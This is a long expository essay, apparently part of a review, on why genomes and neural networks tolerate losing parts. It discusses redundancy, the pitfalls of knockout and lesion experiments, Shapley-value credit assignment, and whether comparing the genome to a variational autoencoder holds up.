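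Simulations also support the by-product explanation. *Mutational Robustness of Gene Regulatory Networks* (van Dijk, van Mourik and van Ham, 2012) cites earlier models in which tolerance of noise was highly correlated with tolerance of mutation, and nearly all networks could become more robust through gradual rewiring. Draghi and Whitlock (2015) suggest that when populations evolve in response to noise, their tolerance of mutation may change in parallel.

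A model that has never undergone selection is better evidence for intrinsic tolerance. In 2000, von Dassow and colleagues simulated the network of genes that maintains the boundaries between a fly's body segments. The network kept producing the right pattern when they varied its reaction rates widely. Krakauer cautions that this robustness depends on the reactions being saturated, so further increases in their inputs make little difference. Changing a reaction rate is also a milder test than removing a gene, as the ten-enzyme pathway showed.

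### Energy as a general reserve

In *Power provides protection* (2017), Plech, Tomala and colleagues compared how well 15 yeast strains tolerated random mutations. They treated the strains with a chemical that mostly changes single DNA letters. The strains acquired mutations at similar rates, but growth declined much more in some than in others. The most tolerant strains tended to have highly active genes for respiration, which uses oxygen to extract energy from food.

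Three further tests supported a link with energy. The tolerant strains grew well on ethanol, which yeast can use only by respiring, but not especially well on glucose. A drug that blocks respiration slowed many mutants more than it slowed normal yeast. Extra copies of the gene for cytochrome *c*, a protein needed for respiration, made 311 mutants grow about 2 per cent faster on average but did not measurably benefit normal yeast.

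The boost closed less than a tenth of the gap between the mutants and normal yeast, so energy is only part of the explanation. Still, it shows that a cell can tolerate many mutations better without a backup for each affected gene. Respiration is useful whether or not a cell has mutations, so this protection is probably a by-product of selection for growth.

### Telling the explanations apart

In their pure forms, the three explanations make different predictions about how tolerant of mutation a population or network should be:

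| Test | Direct selection | By-product | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the mutation rate in constant conditions | tolerance rises | no change | no change |
| Vary the conditions at the same mutation rate | no change | tolerance rises | no change |
| Choose working networks at random, with no history of selection | mostly fragile | mostly fragile | already tolerant |

The digital organisms fit direct selection, the parasites fit the by-product explanation, and the fly segment network fits the intrinsic one, so different forms of tolerance may well have different causes. Direct selection is the least plausible of the three for a dedicated backup gene in an animal with a small population, because mutations in any one gene are so rare. Accidents and changing conditions are frequent enough to preserve such a gene, but the *HTZ1* and Hsp90 experiments make it unsafe to assume that one that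 protects against them also protects against mutation.

Comparing living species can't show whether selection directly favored protection against mutations, because their ancestors aren't available for testing. Laboratory evolution avoids this problem. In 2002, Fares and colleagues let *E. coli* accumulate mutations until its fitness had almost halved, then made it produce extra GroEL, a bacterial protein that helps other proteins fold. The bacteria recovered significantly in rich medium but not in poor medium, which suggests that the protection takes a lot of resources. De Visser and colleagues later proposed letting ordinary *E. coli* and strains with an unusually high mutation rate evolve side by side, and comparing how much GroEL they came to make. If only the fast-mutating strains evolved to make more of it under constant conditions, direct selection would be the natural explanation.

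## What a removal experiment can and cannot show

Most of the evidence so far comes from removing a part and observing what changes. A part may still do something even if nothing changes when it is removed, and a function that disappears may not have been located in the removed part.

### Two causes and no visible effect

Suppose that a cell grows if either gene A or gene B works:

| Working genes | Does the cell grow? |
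|---|---|
| A and B | yes |
| A only | yes |
| B only | yes |
| neither | no |

Deleting gene A or gene B alone has no effect, but deleting both kills the cell. The single deletions therefore show only that the cell can do without either gene while it has the other, not that the genes do nothing.

Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has several causes, each sufficient without the others. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and shatter it. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. By that test the shattering depends on neither rock, yet it seems wrong to say that neither rock broke the bottle. Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them.

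Lewis gave more attention to preemption, in which one cause acts and a second would have acted in its place. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but another rock would have broken it anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led Lewis to revise his theory radically. The later version also considers whether changing the cause would change how or when the effect happens. Mueller counts the self-repair of language models as preemption. A backup that does little while the main part works will seem useless if researchers remove only the backup.

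J. L. Mackie's 1965 theory of causation fits genes better. He proposed that a cause is at least an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient (*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose a cell makes a product if it has enzymes A and P, or B and Q. A is insufficient because it needs P, but the first route cannot work without A. That route is sufficient to make the product but unnecessary because the cell also has the second. Deleting A then has no effect, although A is an INUS condition of the product.

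Mackie held that an INUS condition such as A is the cause on a particular occasion only if it is present and no other sufficient condition is. If both routes are running, A fails that requirement. His theory therefore describes what A can do, but leaves open how much of the effect to attribute to A.

Researchers disagree about how common overdetermination is. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls it ubiquitous in both biological and artificial networks. Mueller pointed out in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated the simultaneous kind in a large language model, where contributions usually add up and each removal has at least some effect. But a case that only comes close to overdetermination can mislead researchers just as badly. Suppose either of two neurons alone can drive a third to 95 per cent of its maximum activity, and both together drive it to 99 per cent. Removing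 either one lowers the activity by 4 percentage points. A researcher who ignores effects smaller than 5 points would dismiss both neurons as unimportant, even if the third is silent when both are removed.

### Effects that cancel out

A part can also seem to do nothing because it has two opposite effects. Birth control pills, for example, slightly raise the risk of blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises it too. *When Dependence Disappears* uses this well-known case to explain faithfulness, an assumption behind many methods for inferring causes from statistics. The assumption is roughly that causally connected things are also statistically related, because opposite effects do not cancel exactly.

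Suppose the contraceptive pill directly causes 3 extra cases of thrombosis per 10,000 women, pregnancy causes 10 extra cases per 10,000 pregnant women, and the pill lowers the share of women who become pregnant by 30 percentage points. Per 10,000 women, the pill then causes 3 cases and prevents 0.30 × 10 = 3. Even a perfect experiment would find no difference in thrombosis between women with and without the pill, because it would measure only the net effect.

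Evolution makes such an exact balance far more common than chance would. In 2000, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that if the strengths of causes took random values from a continuous range, the probability of exact cancellation would be zero. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replies that a number picked at random from a continuous line also has zero probability of being a fraction, yet people meet fractions all the time because they do not pick numbers at random. The strengths of causes in living organisms are not random either, because organisms with poorly balanced regulation tended to die.

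Her example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the water's saltiness changes with the tides. The slugs can seal themselves off from the water, and two kinds of pump in their muscle cells work together to keep the balance of ions steady. The saltiness outside affects the cells in several ways, but over a wide range it is statistically unrelated to the saltiness inside. A biologist with only those two measurements would conclude that the water does not affect the cells.

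Compensation has the same effect on removal experiments. Losing a part lowers performance, the system's response raises it again, and the two changes may roughly cancel. Any remaining difference smaller than the measurement error will go undetected. Measurements can also come too late to detect the change. Andersen notes that if a process returns to balance within 50 milliseconds, an instrument that samples it every 500 milliseconds will miss the adjustment. Similarly, someone who first examined Noda and colleagues' mice three days after the operation would have found a normal map of sounds.

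*When Dependence Disappears* describes another kind of cancellation, which requires no finely tuned balance. If a part helps in some states of the system and hinders in others, its average effect can be close to zero. Suppose an attention head raises the score of the correct word by 1 in half of a set of texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Removing the head changes the score for every text but leaves the average unchanged, so researchers could wrongly conclude that the head has no effect. They can easily avoid this error by looking at the texts separately, but only if they know which differences between texts matter.

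### A chip without game transistors

The opposite error is to assume that if removing a part stops a function, the function is located in that part. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods from neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether the game still drew its first picture.

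| Games that failed | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 1,560 | 44% |
| two | 200 | 6% |
| one | 186 | 5% |
| none | 1,565 | 45% |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip's transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A transistor like the 186 in the third row can be critical to only one game because that game needs a particular operation while starting up and the other two do not. A fourth game might need the same operation, and the transistor would then be critical to both. A neuroscientist who treated this result like one from a brain might conclude that some transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong, but the chip has no such transistors.

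Even a stricter standard of evidence, the double dissociation, would not prevent this mistake. It requires that damage to one part impair task X but not task Y, and that damage to another part impair Y but not X. Neuroscientists often take this as strong evidence that the two parts have separate functions. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and one that only Space Invaders needs would meet the standard. The two transistors would do different things, but neither would have a function related to the content of its game. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation, such as one piece of arithmetic, so that the test isolated one function.

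The chip also contrasts usefully with genomes and brains because its designers did not use distributed encoding. Each transistor has a fixed place in a particular circuit, which normally fails without it. As expected, the chip has a larger share of critical parts than yeast does. Removing any one of 44 per cent of the chip's transistors stops all three games, while 19 per cent of yeast genes are essential on rich medium.

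Forty-five per cent of the transistors could fail individually with no visible effect, even though the system has no distributed encoding. A large number of harmless removals is therefore poor evidence that a system has distributed encoding. Some of these transistors probably belong to circuits that the games did not use while starting. Others may already have been on whenever their state mattered, so forcing them on changed nothing. The test was also lenient, since a game that drew one picture and then crashed would count as unharmed.

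Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains have far more redundancy than the chip, so the percentages do not apply to brains. The chip still shows that removals can be harmless for reasons other than redundancy, and one such example is enough to caution against reading too much into harmless removals in brains.

### Removing parts in combination

The most direct way to find overlapping causes is to remove several parts at once. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, did this with a network of 19 neurons that played Space Invaders. The network received 12 numbers summarising the screen and chose among six actions. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play.

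Removing neuron 0 made little difference to the score, but removing only its connection to itself did much more damage than removing the whole neuron, and more than cutting any other single connection. The usual reasoning would have dismissed the neuron based on the first result alone.

The reason is that neuron 0 stands for taking no action. An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without this self-connection, neuron 0 becomes too active and the player stands still while the aliens shoot. Removing the whole neuron prevents this because the network can no longer select "no action". Cutting the connection from the input neuron also prevents it, although the same cut has almost no effect in an otherwise intact network.

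A second lesion can therefore undo the harm from a first. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect, after experiments by James Sprague in the 1960s. Cats that could not see one half of the world after damage to the cortex regained some sight when he damaged a structure on the other side of the brain. Similarly, some of the yeast cells survived the loss of an essential gene because they lost another gene as well. Removing one part at a time would not reveal any of these interactions.

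### Switching on, weakening and acting quickly

Researchers can also force a part on, which can separate explanations that removal cannot. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two parts, A and B, each copy an input, and the output is on if either of them is on. If a researcher removes either part and keeps the other, the output still matches the input, so "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" fit equally well. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the first two are equally simple. But if the researcher switches A on while the input is off, the output comes on, which rules out "B does it". Doing the same with B rules out "A does it".

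Mueller recommends both removing active parts and activating inactive ones. However, forcing a part on shows what it can do, not necessarily what it normally does, as with the rat that could notice the activation of a single neuron.

Weakening a part can expose a backup with limited capacity. Suppose that genes A and B each make 70 units of a protein and the cell needs 60. Deleting A leaves 70 units, so the cell is fine. If B's output is halved, the cell has 105 units with A but only 35 without it, so deleting A becomes fatal. Weakening genes instead of deleting them is also how the yeast map could include essential genes. Mild reductions can hide a part's importance, as the pathway of ten enzymes showed, so a series of reductions is more informative than one.

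Removing a part suddenly and reversibly can reveal what it does before the system compensates. If performance falls and then recovers while the part is still missing, something else has adjusted. If performance recovers only when the part is restored, the part was probably needed while it was missing. But sudden removal can also disturb intact parts, as it did in the finches.

### Dividing the credit

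After testing many combinations, researchers need a way to measure how much each part contributes. In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for sharing a group's gains among its members. Applied to parts, the method starts with none, adds them one at a time in some order, and credits each part with the improvement it makes when added. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

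With two parts there are two orders. If a working system is worth 1 and a failed one 0, the credits are:

| Order | A-or-B: credit to A, B | A-and-B: credit to A, B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B, then A | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| average | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

The first part added gets the credit when either part is enough, and the second gets it when the system needs both. Averaged over the two possible orders, A and B each receive one half in both cases. This averaging corrects the error of single removals, which would give both parts in the A-or-B system a value of zero.

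A serious limitation of Shapley values is that they measure each part's contribution, which alone does not determine how robust the system is. The A-or-B system survives any single loss and the A-and-B system survives none, but their Shapley values are identical. In both imaginary networks of 100 parts, the parts are interchangeable, so each has a value of 1/100, even though one network degrades gracefully and the other collapses at the forty-first loss.

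Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also measured interactions. They compared the value of two parts together with the sum of each part's value when the other is missing. For A-or-B, the pair has a value of 1 and so does each part alone, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. For A-and-B, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, which indicates that each part depends on the other. In the game network, neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, and most of that value came from its connection to itself.

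A group can matter a lot even if each member has a small value. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra, where the other string players can usually cover for one who is missing, but losing the whole string section would badly damage the performance.

The main practical obstacle is the number of combinations. Each part can be present or absent, so *N* parts have 2ᴺ combinations. Nineteen neurons have 524,288, and for the roughly 4,800 nonessential genes of yeast, the number has more than 1,400 digits. Even for their small network, Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from 1,000 random orders instead of testing every combination. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method to patients, treating 150 brain areas and the rest of the brain as the parts.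 Patients can supply only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and the layout of the arteries largely determines which ones.

Random sampling works badly when a system has many critical parts. Suppose a yeast cell needs all 1,105 essential genes and at least one of two backup genes, A and B. In a random order, A gets credit only if every essential gene comes before it and B comes after it. The probability of this is 1/(1,106 × 1,107), or about one in 1.2 million. A sample of 1,000 orders would almost certainly give A a value of zero, and a single deletion gives the same wrong result. For genes, removing two or three from a healthy cell is more practical than sampling all combinations equally.

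Researchers who already know one part of a backup system can shorten the search. Mueller points out that they can remove that part and then look for others that have become important. With simultaneous overdetermination, they have no such starting point, because no single removal helps identify the parts involved.

### Four readings of a null result

If removing a part has no visible effect, there are at least four possible explanations: redundancy, compensation, a test that was too weak or measured the wrong thing, and true irrelevance to the function. The null result is the same in all four cases, so only further experiments can distinguish them:

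| Explanations to separate | Experiment | Telling result |
|---|---|---|
| redundancy or compensation | remove the part suddenly and measure at once | a temporary drop suggests compensation |
| redundancy or a weak test | remove the suspected backup too, and repeat the same test | extra harm shows redundancy, and that the test can detect the loss |
| redundancy or irrelevance | remove the part from a system that already lacks the backup | harm rules out irrelevance |
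| compensation or a weak test | repeat the same test immediately after a sudden removal | a temporary drop shows that the test works |
| compensation or irrelevance | stop the other parts from adjusting, then remove the part | harm rules out irrelevance |
| a weak test or irrelevance | use harder tasks, other conditions and more precise measurements | harm rules out irrelevance |

These experiments are easier to interpret when they find harm than when they don't. If a double removal is harmless, the researchers may have chosen the wrong backup, or there may be a third component that can do the same job. If a sudden removal causes no drop in performance, the system may have compensated faster than anyone could measure. Language models compensate within a single prediction, but researchers can hold the later parts of the model at their original activity to see what the answer would have been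 if those parts hadn't responded. Biologists can't hold the rest of a living cell fixed in this way, but they can delete a gene they suspect of responding.

Irrelevance is the hardest of the four to establish, because no experiment covers every function and condition. A null result can only set an upper limit on the harm under the conditions tested, and natural selection can still act on harm that yeast growth tests miss.

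More than one explanation can also be true at once. In the mice without myoglobin, compensation and an undemanding test both helped hide the loss.

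## Genomes and neural networks compared

Premise 4 is that spreading functions over many parts protects genomes and neural networks for the same reason. The most developed argument that the two are alike is *The Genomic Code*, in which Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to a variational autoencoder, a type of artificial neural network.

### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney propose that the genome is a generative model, a compressed description from which development can produce new members of a species. Biologists have also described it as a blueprint, a program and a recipe, but Mitchell and Cheney find problems with all three. A blueprint has a separate part for each part of the finished building, whereas DNA has no such correspondence with the body. A program suggests explicit instructions that run in order. They consider a recipe closer, because it relies on chemistry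 for much of the result, but too vague to build a theory on.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Suppose the inputs are pictures of horses, each with 4,096 pixels. The first half of the network, the encoder, narrows from layer to layer until only 20 numbers are left, which researchers call latent variables. The second half, the decoder, expands those numbers back into a picture. Training adjusts the weights in both halves until the output resembles the input. Twenty numbers are too few to record every pixel, so they come to represent whatever differs most between one horse picture and another, such as posture or lighting, and each number usually reflects a mixture of these differences.

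A variational autoencoder adds noise. For each latent variable, the encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives

*z* = μ + σ × ε,

where ε is a new random number each time, usually between −2 and 2. If μ is 1.2 and σ is 0.3, the decoder might receive 1.0 on one occasion and 1.4 on another, and it has to produce much the same horse from both. Training also penalises very small spreads and means far from zero, since otherwise the network could make the noise negligible. Once training is complete, random latent values fed into the decoder produce new horses.

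In Mitchell and Cheney's comparison, evolution is the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the developing embryo is the decoder. The genome's size is consistent with compression. A human has about 3 billion DNA letters and roughly 30 trillion cells, or about 10,000 cells per letter, so the DNA could not list the type and position of every cell.

Mitchell and Cheney also revive a picture that the biologist Conrad Waddington published in 1957, in which a developing cell is a ball rolling down a landscape and each valley leads to a different type of cell. Underneath, ropes tied to pegs, which represent genes, pull the surface into shape. Many genes pull on each point of the landscape and each gene pulls on many points, so the encoding is fully distributed.

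They give two reasons to expect robustness. First, if many variables jointly shape each feature, the system should often tolerate a change in one of them. Second, because molecules in cells behave partly at random, an embryo, like the decoder, always has to cope with some variation. It should therefore also cope with mutations whose effects are no larger than the usual noise.

Both reasons explain tolerance of small changes better than tolerance of losses. In the horse example, the noise rarely moves the latent variable by more than 0.6, so the decoder isn't trained to handle a shift of 3. Setting the variable to zero might still be harmless, because zero is the middle of its normal range and the result would be a more average horse. But zero is not the average amount of a protein, and an embryo that makes none is in a state that its ancestors' development rarely had to deal with. The argument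 therefore explains the thousands of variants that slightly affect height better than why a mouse can live without myoglobin.

Compression can also reduce robustness. Majority voting, for example, needs at least three copies of a message, and a fully compressed description would keep only one. Mitchell and Cheney list both compression and robustness among the properties of their model. The two are compatible only if the genome, though tiny compared with the body it describes, still has room for redundancy.

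Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge several differences between genomes and neural networks. An embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows, and each new type of cell changes which parts of the genome are readable. An artificial network starts training with random weights, while an animal inherits a finished model. Randomness enters through the latent variables in an autoencoder but through decoding in an embryo. They claim only that the genome and the variational autoencoder are both generative models, not that the genome is a variational autoencoder. In *Discussion w/ Kevin Mitchell, Nick Cheney, & Ben Hartl* on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Mitchell said he expected critics to call the comparison a fad, like earlier comparisons of the brain to clocks and hydraulics.

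### Evolution as learning

Evolution can be the encoder only if natural selection adjusts gene networks roughly as training adjusts artificial ones. Watson and Szathmáry (*How Can Evolution Learn?*, 2016) argued that new results formally link the two processes, and that learning theory might explain how evolution improves its ability to produce useful variation.

Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, give a fuller account. They treat a gene's activity as depending on a weighted sum of the activities of other genes, as in the simulated gene networks described earlier. Suppose that each gene is on (+1) or off (−1), and that selection favours gene *i* being on when gene *j* is on. A mutation that raises the weight from *j* to *i* makes that outcome more reliable, so selection tends to keep it. If selection instead favours *i* being off when *j* is on, it keeps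 mutations that lower the weight. The favoured change in the weight has the same sign as

*S*ᵢ × *S*ⱼ,

the product of the two favoured states. Hopfield's network stores a pattern by adding exactly this product to each weight. Neuroscientists call the general principle Hebbian learning and often summarise it as "neurons that fire together wire together".

Selection keeps random changes that help, without using the rule explicitly. Watson and colleagues note that this leads in the same direction as calculating the right correction, at least if each change affects one connection at a time. Like Hopfield's network, the resulting gene network tends to restore a favoured pattern when a few genes have the wrong activity.

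Genomes do resemble associative memories in this way, but the resemblance offers limited protection against a knockout. The other genes can correct a gene that is off when it should be on, but they can't switch on a gene that is no longer there. The network protects the pattern of activity, and the animal also needs the chemistry that each protein performs. For example, a red blood cell without a working haemoglobin gene could have every other gene set correctly and still be unable to carry oxygen.

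Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, extends the comparison to very large networks. He compares regulatory connections to adjustable parameters, past environments to training data and new environments to test data. Machine-learning researchers have found that networks with far more parameters than they need to fit their training data often do better on new data than smaller ones. Frank predicts that organisms with more complex gene regulation should likewise find more general solutions, so yeast should generalise better than bacteria. He presents no new data, and his prediction is about new environments rather than missing genes.

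His emphasis on spare parameters still usefully balances the emphasis on compression. Suppose that a gene works properly when two regulatory inputs add up to 1. Strengths of 0.5 and 0.5 work, and so do 0.2 and 0.8, or 1 and 0. Evolution can drift between these solutions without changing the gene's activity. But the solutions differ in how well they tolerate the loss of an input, so having many of them does not guarantee that a system has found a tolerant one. With strengths of 0.5 and 0.5, losing either input halves the total. With 1 and 0, losing the second input does nothing, but losing the first removes the whole signal.

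*How evolution learns to generalise* describes how organisms can evolve robust designs that reliably produce whatever selection favoured in the past, but these designs may be inflexible when the environment changes.

Supporters of the comparison disagree about where the learning happens. *The Stacked Autoencoder Evolution Hypothesis* (2026) places it inside self-replication, while Watson and Szathmáry look to evolutionary history. Livnat and Papadimitriou's published response to them, *Evolution and Learning* (2016), brings in gene fusion and the mechanisms of mutation. In *Evolution by natural induction*, Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025) argue that some adaptation needs no natural selection at all. If the connections in a physical network give way slightly under stress, and something occasionally disturbs the network, it can reorganise itself in a way equivalent to associative learning. That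 would make the likeness very general, so we could learn little from it about genomes and brains in particular.

### Objections to the coding metaphor

Much of the published criticism concerns coding metaphors in general. *Is the coding metaphor relevant for the genome?* argues that many objections to the neural coding metaphor also apply to the genetic code. On that view, part of the similarity between genomes and brains comes from scientists misdescribing both in the same way.

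*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) objects more specifically that development is more the outcome of interacting processes than the decoding of a description. At first, an embryo's limb bud contains only the precursors of bone and skin. Muscles, blood vessels and nerves then develop in coordination around the bones, so the genome does not need to specify the route of each vessel. If a mutation lengthens a bone, the surrounding tissues can grow to fit.

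This matters for Premise 3 because it offers a source of robustness other than distributed encoding. A blood vessel that grows towards tissue short of oxygen will reach it whether or not many genes determined the tissue's position. The idea does not necessarily conflict with Mitchell and Cheney's view that the genome merely constrains self-organising processes. *What does evolution make?* accepts the generative model and still attributes much of the robustness to the physiological layer between genes and the body.

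Gene regulation can be used to argue for or against comparing genomes to neural networks. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) argues that no human technology works like the genome, so technological metaphors will always fall short. But it also describes how many enhancers (stretches of DNA that help to switch genes on) can influence each gene and each enhancer can influence several genes, which looks a lot like distributed encoding.

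Karen Adelman, a biologist at Harvard, told the magazine that the logic of human gene regulation is more like "AND" than "OR", meaning that several signals combine to determine a gene's activity. If a gene strictly required all its signals, each one would be critical. Adelman adds that regulation is tunable, so losing one signal may only reduce the gene's activity. Knowing that many signals influence a gene therefore isn't enough to tell whether it can do without one of them.

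### Losing a kind and losing an instance

A more basic problem with comparing a knockout to a dead neuron is that the knockout removes a gene from every cell of the body, and with it every molecule of the protein. A neuron's death usually leaves many other cells of the same type, so a knockout is more like the loss of every neuron of one type.

The difference also applies to yeast, which has only one cell. A typical yeast protein is present in a few thousand copies, and knocking out its gene eliminates all of them. Destroying a single protein molecule would be closer to killing a single neuron, and should have no noticeable effect on the yeast.

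It is therefore fairer to compare a knockout with the loss of a whole type of neuron, or of a transmitter, a chemical that neurons release to signal to other cells. In 1995, Zhou and Palmiter bred mice whose neurons could not make dopamine. The mice moved little, stopped eating and died at about four weeks old unless they received L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine.

Narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep uncontrollably, is an even clearer case. In 2000, Thannickal and colleagues found that people with the disorder had lost 85 to 95 per cent of the neurons that make the transmitter orexin. A healthy brain has only about 70,000 of these, fewer than one in a million of its 86 billion neurons. An ageing cortex may lose about 70,000 neurons in a day without obvious harm, by the estimate given earlier.

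Losing a whole type of neuron is not always disastrous, however. Alenina and colleagues reported in 2009 that mice without serotonin in the brain grew slowly and often died young, but many reached adulthood. In worms, biologists have found only two of the 118 types of neuron to be essential in the laboratory, and one of these, M4, is essential only on ordinary food. About a quarter of the worm's genes are essential. Comparing genes with types of neuron, rather than with single neurons, therefore does not remove the whole difference. Part of the remaining difference arises because worms in the laboratory need little behaviour but still need working cells.

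A dead neuron is more fairly compared to one dead cell, or to a single cell that has lost a gene. The gene *PIGA* helps anchor proteins to the surface of cells. It lies on the X chromosome, and each cell uses only one copy, so a single mutation can eliminate its function. Mouse embryos die if every cell lacks a working copy, but losing the gene in a few cells makes no significant difference. In 1999, Araten and colleagues found that healthy people carry about 22 cells without working *PIGA* in every million of one type of white blood cell.

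Even this match is imperfect, because a mutant cell can multiply and a dead neuron cannot. If a cell in a child's retina loses both copies of *RB1*, a gene that restrains cell division, it can grow into a tumour.

The genome also helps to build the brain's neural networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) compressed the weights of artificial networks into much smaller artificial "genomes", and the networks decoded from these genomes performed well without further training. If 10,000 numbers specify a million weights, each number must on average affect at least 100 of them. Damage to one number therefore typically alters many connections instead of one.

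### Where an artificial weight belongs

An artificial weight is a single number, but a language model uses it for every token of every text. Setting it to zero removes it from all these calculations, much as a knockout removes a gene from every cell.

Some models of development make this correspondence explicit. Benedikt Hartl, a physicist who took part in the podcast discussion, described simulated tissues in which every cell contains a copy of the same small neural network. The network's weights act as genes because they determine how each cell changes in response to its surroundings. In 2020, Mordvintsev and colleagues trained such a system to grow into a picture of a lizard. When the training included damage, the lizard could regrow large erased patches. The surviving cells could replace the missing ones because each still had the complete set of weights. If a weight were missing, every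 cell would lack it, so no neighbour could supply it.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), the genome is instead a text that a language model produces when given a certain prompt. When run as a program, the text trains a new model on a file containing the text itself, so the new model can produce it too. Training then corresponds to development, and the genome specifies how to learn the weights but not their values. Zeroing a weight in the trained model would be more like an injury to a body than a mutation. For removal experiments, a weight is still better compared to a gene, because its reuse matters more than its origin.

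A weight is a much smaller part of a neural network than a gene is of a genome, so removing one weight is not an exact match for knocking out one gene. Mitchell and Cheney treat genes as the nodes of a network and the interactions between them as its weights, so a knockout removes a node and all its connections. One human gene is one part in 20,000. The same share of Llama-7B would be about 350,000 weights, or nearly 30 of its hidden units. To match a single-gene knockout in a language model, researchers would have to remove units in groups of about that size.

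### The remaining differences

| | Knocking out a gene | Killing a neuron | Zeroing an artificial weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is lost | the gene's product in every cell | one cell of a type | one connection, for every input |
| Number of parts | about 20,000 in a person | about 86 billion in a person | often billions |
| Copies that remain | none, though related genes may overlap | often many similar cells | usually none |
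| Compensation | changes in gene activity; new mutations over generations | changes in firing and synapses, from at once to over days | changes in later layers within one prediction |
| How the encoding arose | natural selection | genes, development and experience | calculated adjustments to weights |
| Usual test of failure | death or poor growth | a lost behaviour or disturbed activity | worse predictions |

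The effect of losing one part evidently depends more on how the parts combine than on how many there are. The number of parts can explain why one cortical neuron matters so little, but it can't explain the pattern in genomes. If 20,000 genes contributed equally to a total, losing any one would lower it by 0.005 per cent and no gene would be essential, yet some are. The worm C. elegans has only 302 neurons, but it manages without most types of neuron.

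Evolution and network training work differently, which may affect robustness. Engineers train an artificial network by calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusting all the weights accordingly. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a useful mutation can disappear because its carrier also had a harmful one. Mitchell and Cheney list how evolution assigns credit to particular parts of the genome as an open question. Evolution also requires every ancestor of a living animal to have survived, whereas training can continue even if a half-trained network performs terribly.

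Failure is judged very differently in animals and language models. An animal has to breathe, digest, fight infection and do much else. Each of these functions may be well protected, but losing any one of them can kill the animal. By contrast, a language model that can no longer do arithmetic can still write French.

This has an awkward consequence for distributed encoding. Suppose that a gene contributes to 20 vital functions, and that losing the gene has only a 2 per cent chance of destroying any one of them. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one function fails is

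1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

About a third of such genes would be essential, even though each function would almost always survive. The numbers are invented, but the effect is general. Mitchell and Cheney cite the reuse of the same proteins throughout the embryo as evidence that the genome's encoding is distributed, but this reuse also gives a knockout more ways to be fatal.

### What the analogy gets right and wrong

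The generative model works best for inherited differences between healthy individuals. It leads us to expect that most traits depend on many variants of small effect, and that most variants affect several traits, as geneticists have found. It is also consistent with one ant genome producing workers, soldiers or queens, depending on conditions.

It can also explain how breeders change one trait without changing another, even when the same genes affect both. Suppose an animal's size depends on the sum of two variants, *a* + *b*, and its coat colour depends on the difference, *a* − *b*. Raising both variants by 1 increases size by 2 and leaves the colour unchanged. Mitchell and Cheney compare this to image models in which researchers can alter one feature of a face, such as its apparent age, without changing the others.

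Genomes tolerate most changes to their DNA, as predicted, but this is weak evidence for distributed encoding. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations, nearly all harmless. However, only about 2 per cent of the human genome codes for proteins, and many mutations probably fall where the exact letter hardly matters. A genome without distributed encoding would therefore probably tolerate most mutations too.

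The analogy is weaker for gene knockouts. A large minority of genes are essential, and the generative model does not predict which ones or how many. Artificial networks also have critical parts, such as super weights, but these resemble essential genes mainly because other parts depend on them. Distributed encoding does not explain this similarity in how the two systems fail.

The evidence therefore suggests that genomes and neural networks share mathematics more than mechanism. Weighted sums, stable patterns and spare parameters behave in similar ways whether the parts are genes, neurons or numbers. These similarities can be useful in research. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, tested ideas from population genetics on trained networks and found that they generally held. For example, separate lineages of networks could no longer merge when they had learned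 conflicting conventions, but still could when they had only drifted apart.

But the protection comes from different sources. A cell may survive the loss of a gene because another pathway makes the same product, or because a related gene becomes more active. The mouse cortex recruited neurons that had not responded to sound before. In a language model, rescaling and the release of opposing signals can offset part of a loss without changing any weights. Premise 4 is reasonable if "the same reason" means that these systems sometimes meet the same abstract conditions for robustness, but the evidence is against it if the phrase means that the same process protects them all.

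Researchers could run a more direct test by training a simulated tissue like the lizard to perform many vital functions at once, then comparing the effects of removing one unit from every cell's network with those of killing one cell. If a large minority of the units proved essential while almost any single cell was dispensable, the generative model could account for both the robustness of bodies and the fragility of genomes. Cheney said in the podcast discussion that he is more interested in this kind of use, where biologists probe a computational model for insights into the living system, than in the analogy itself.
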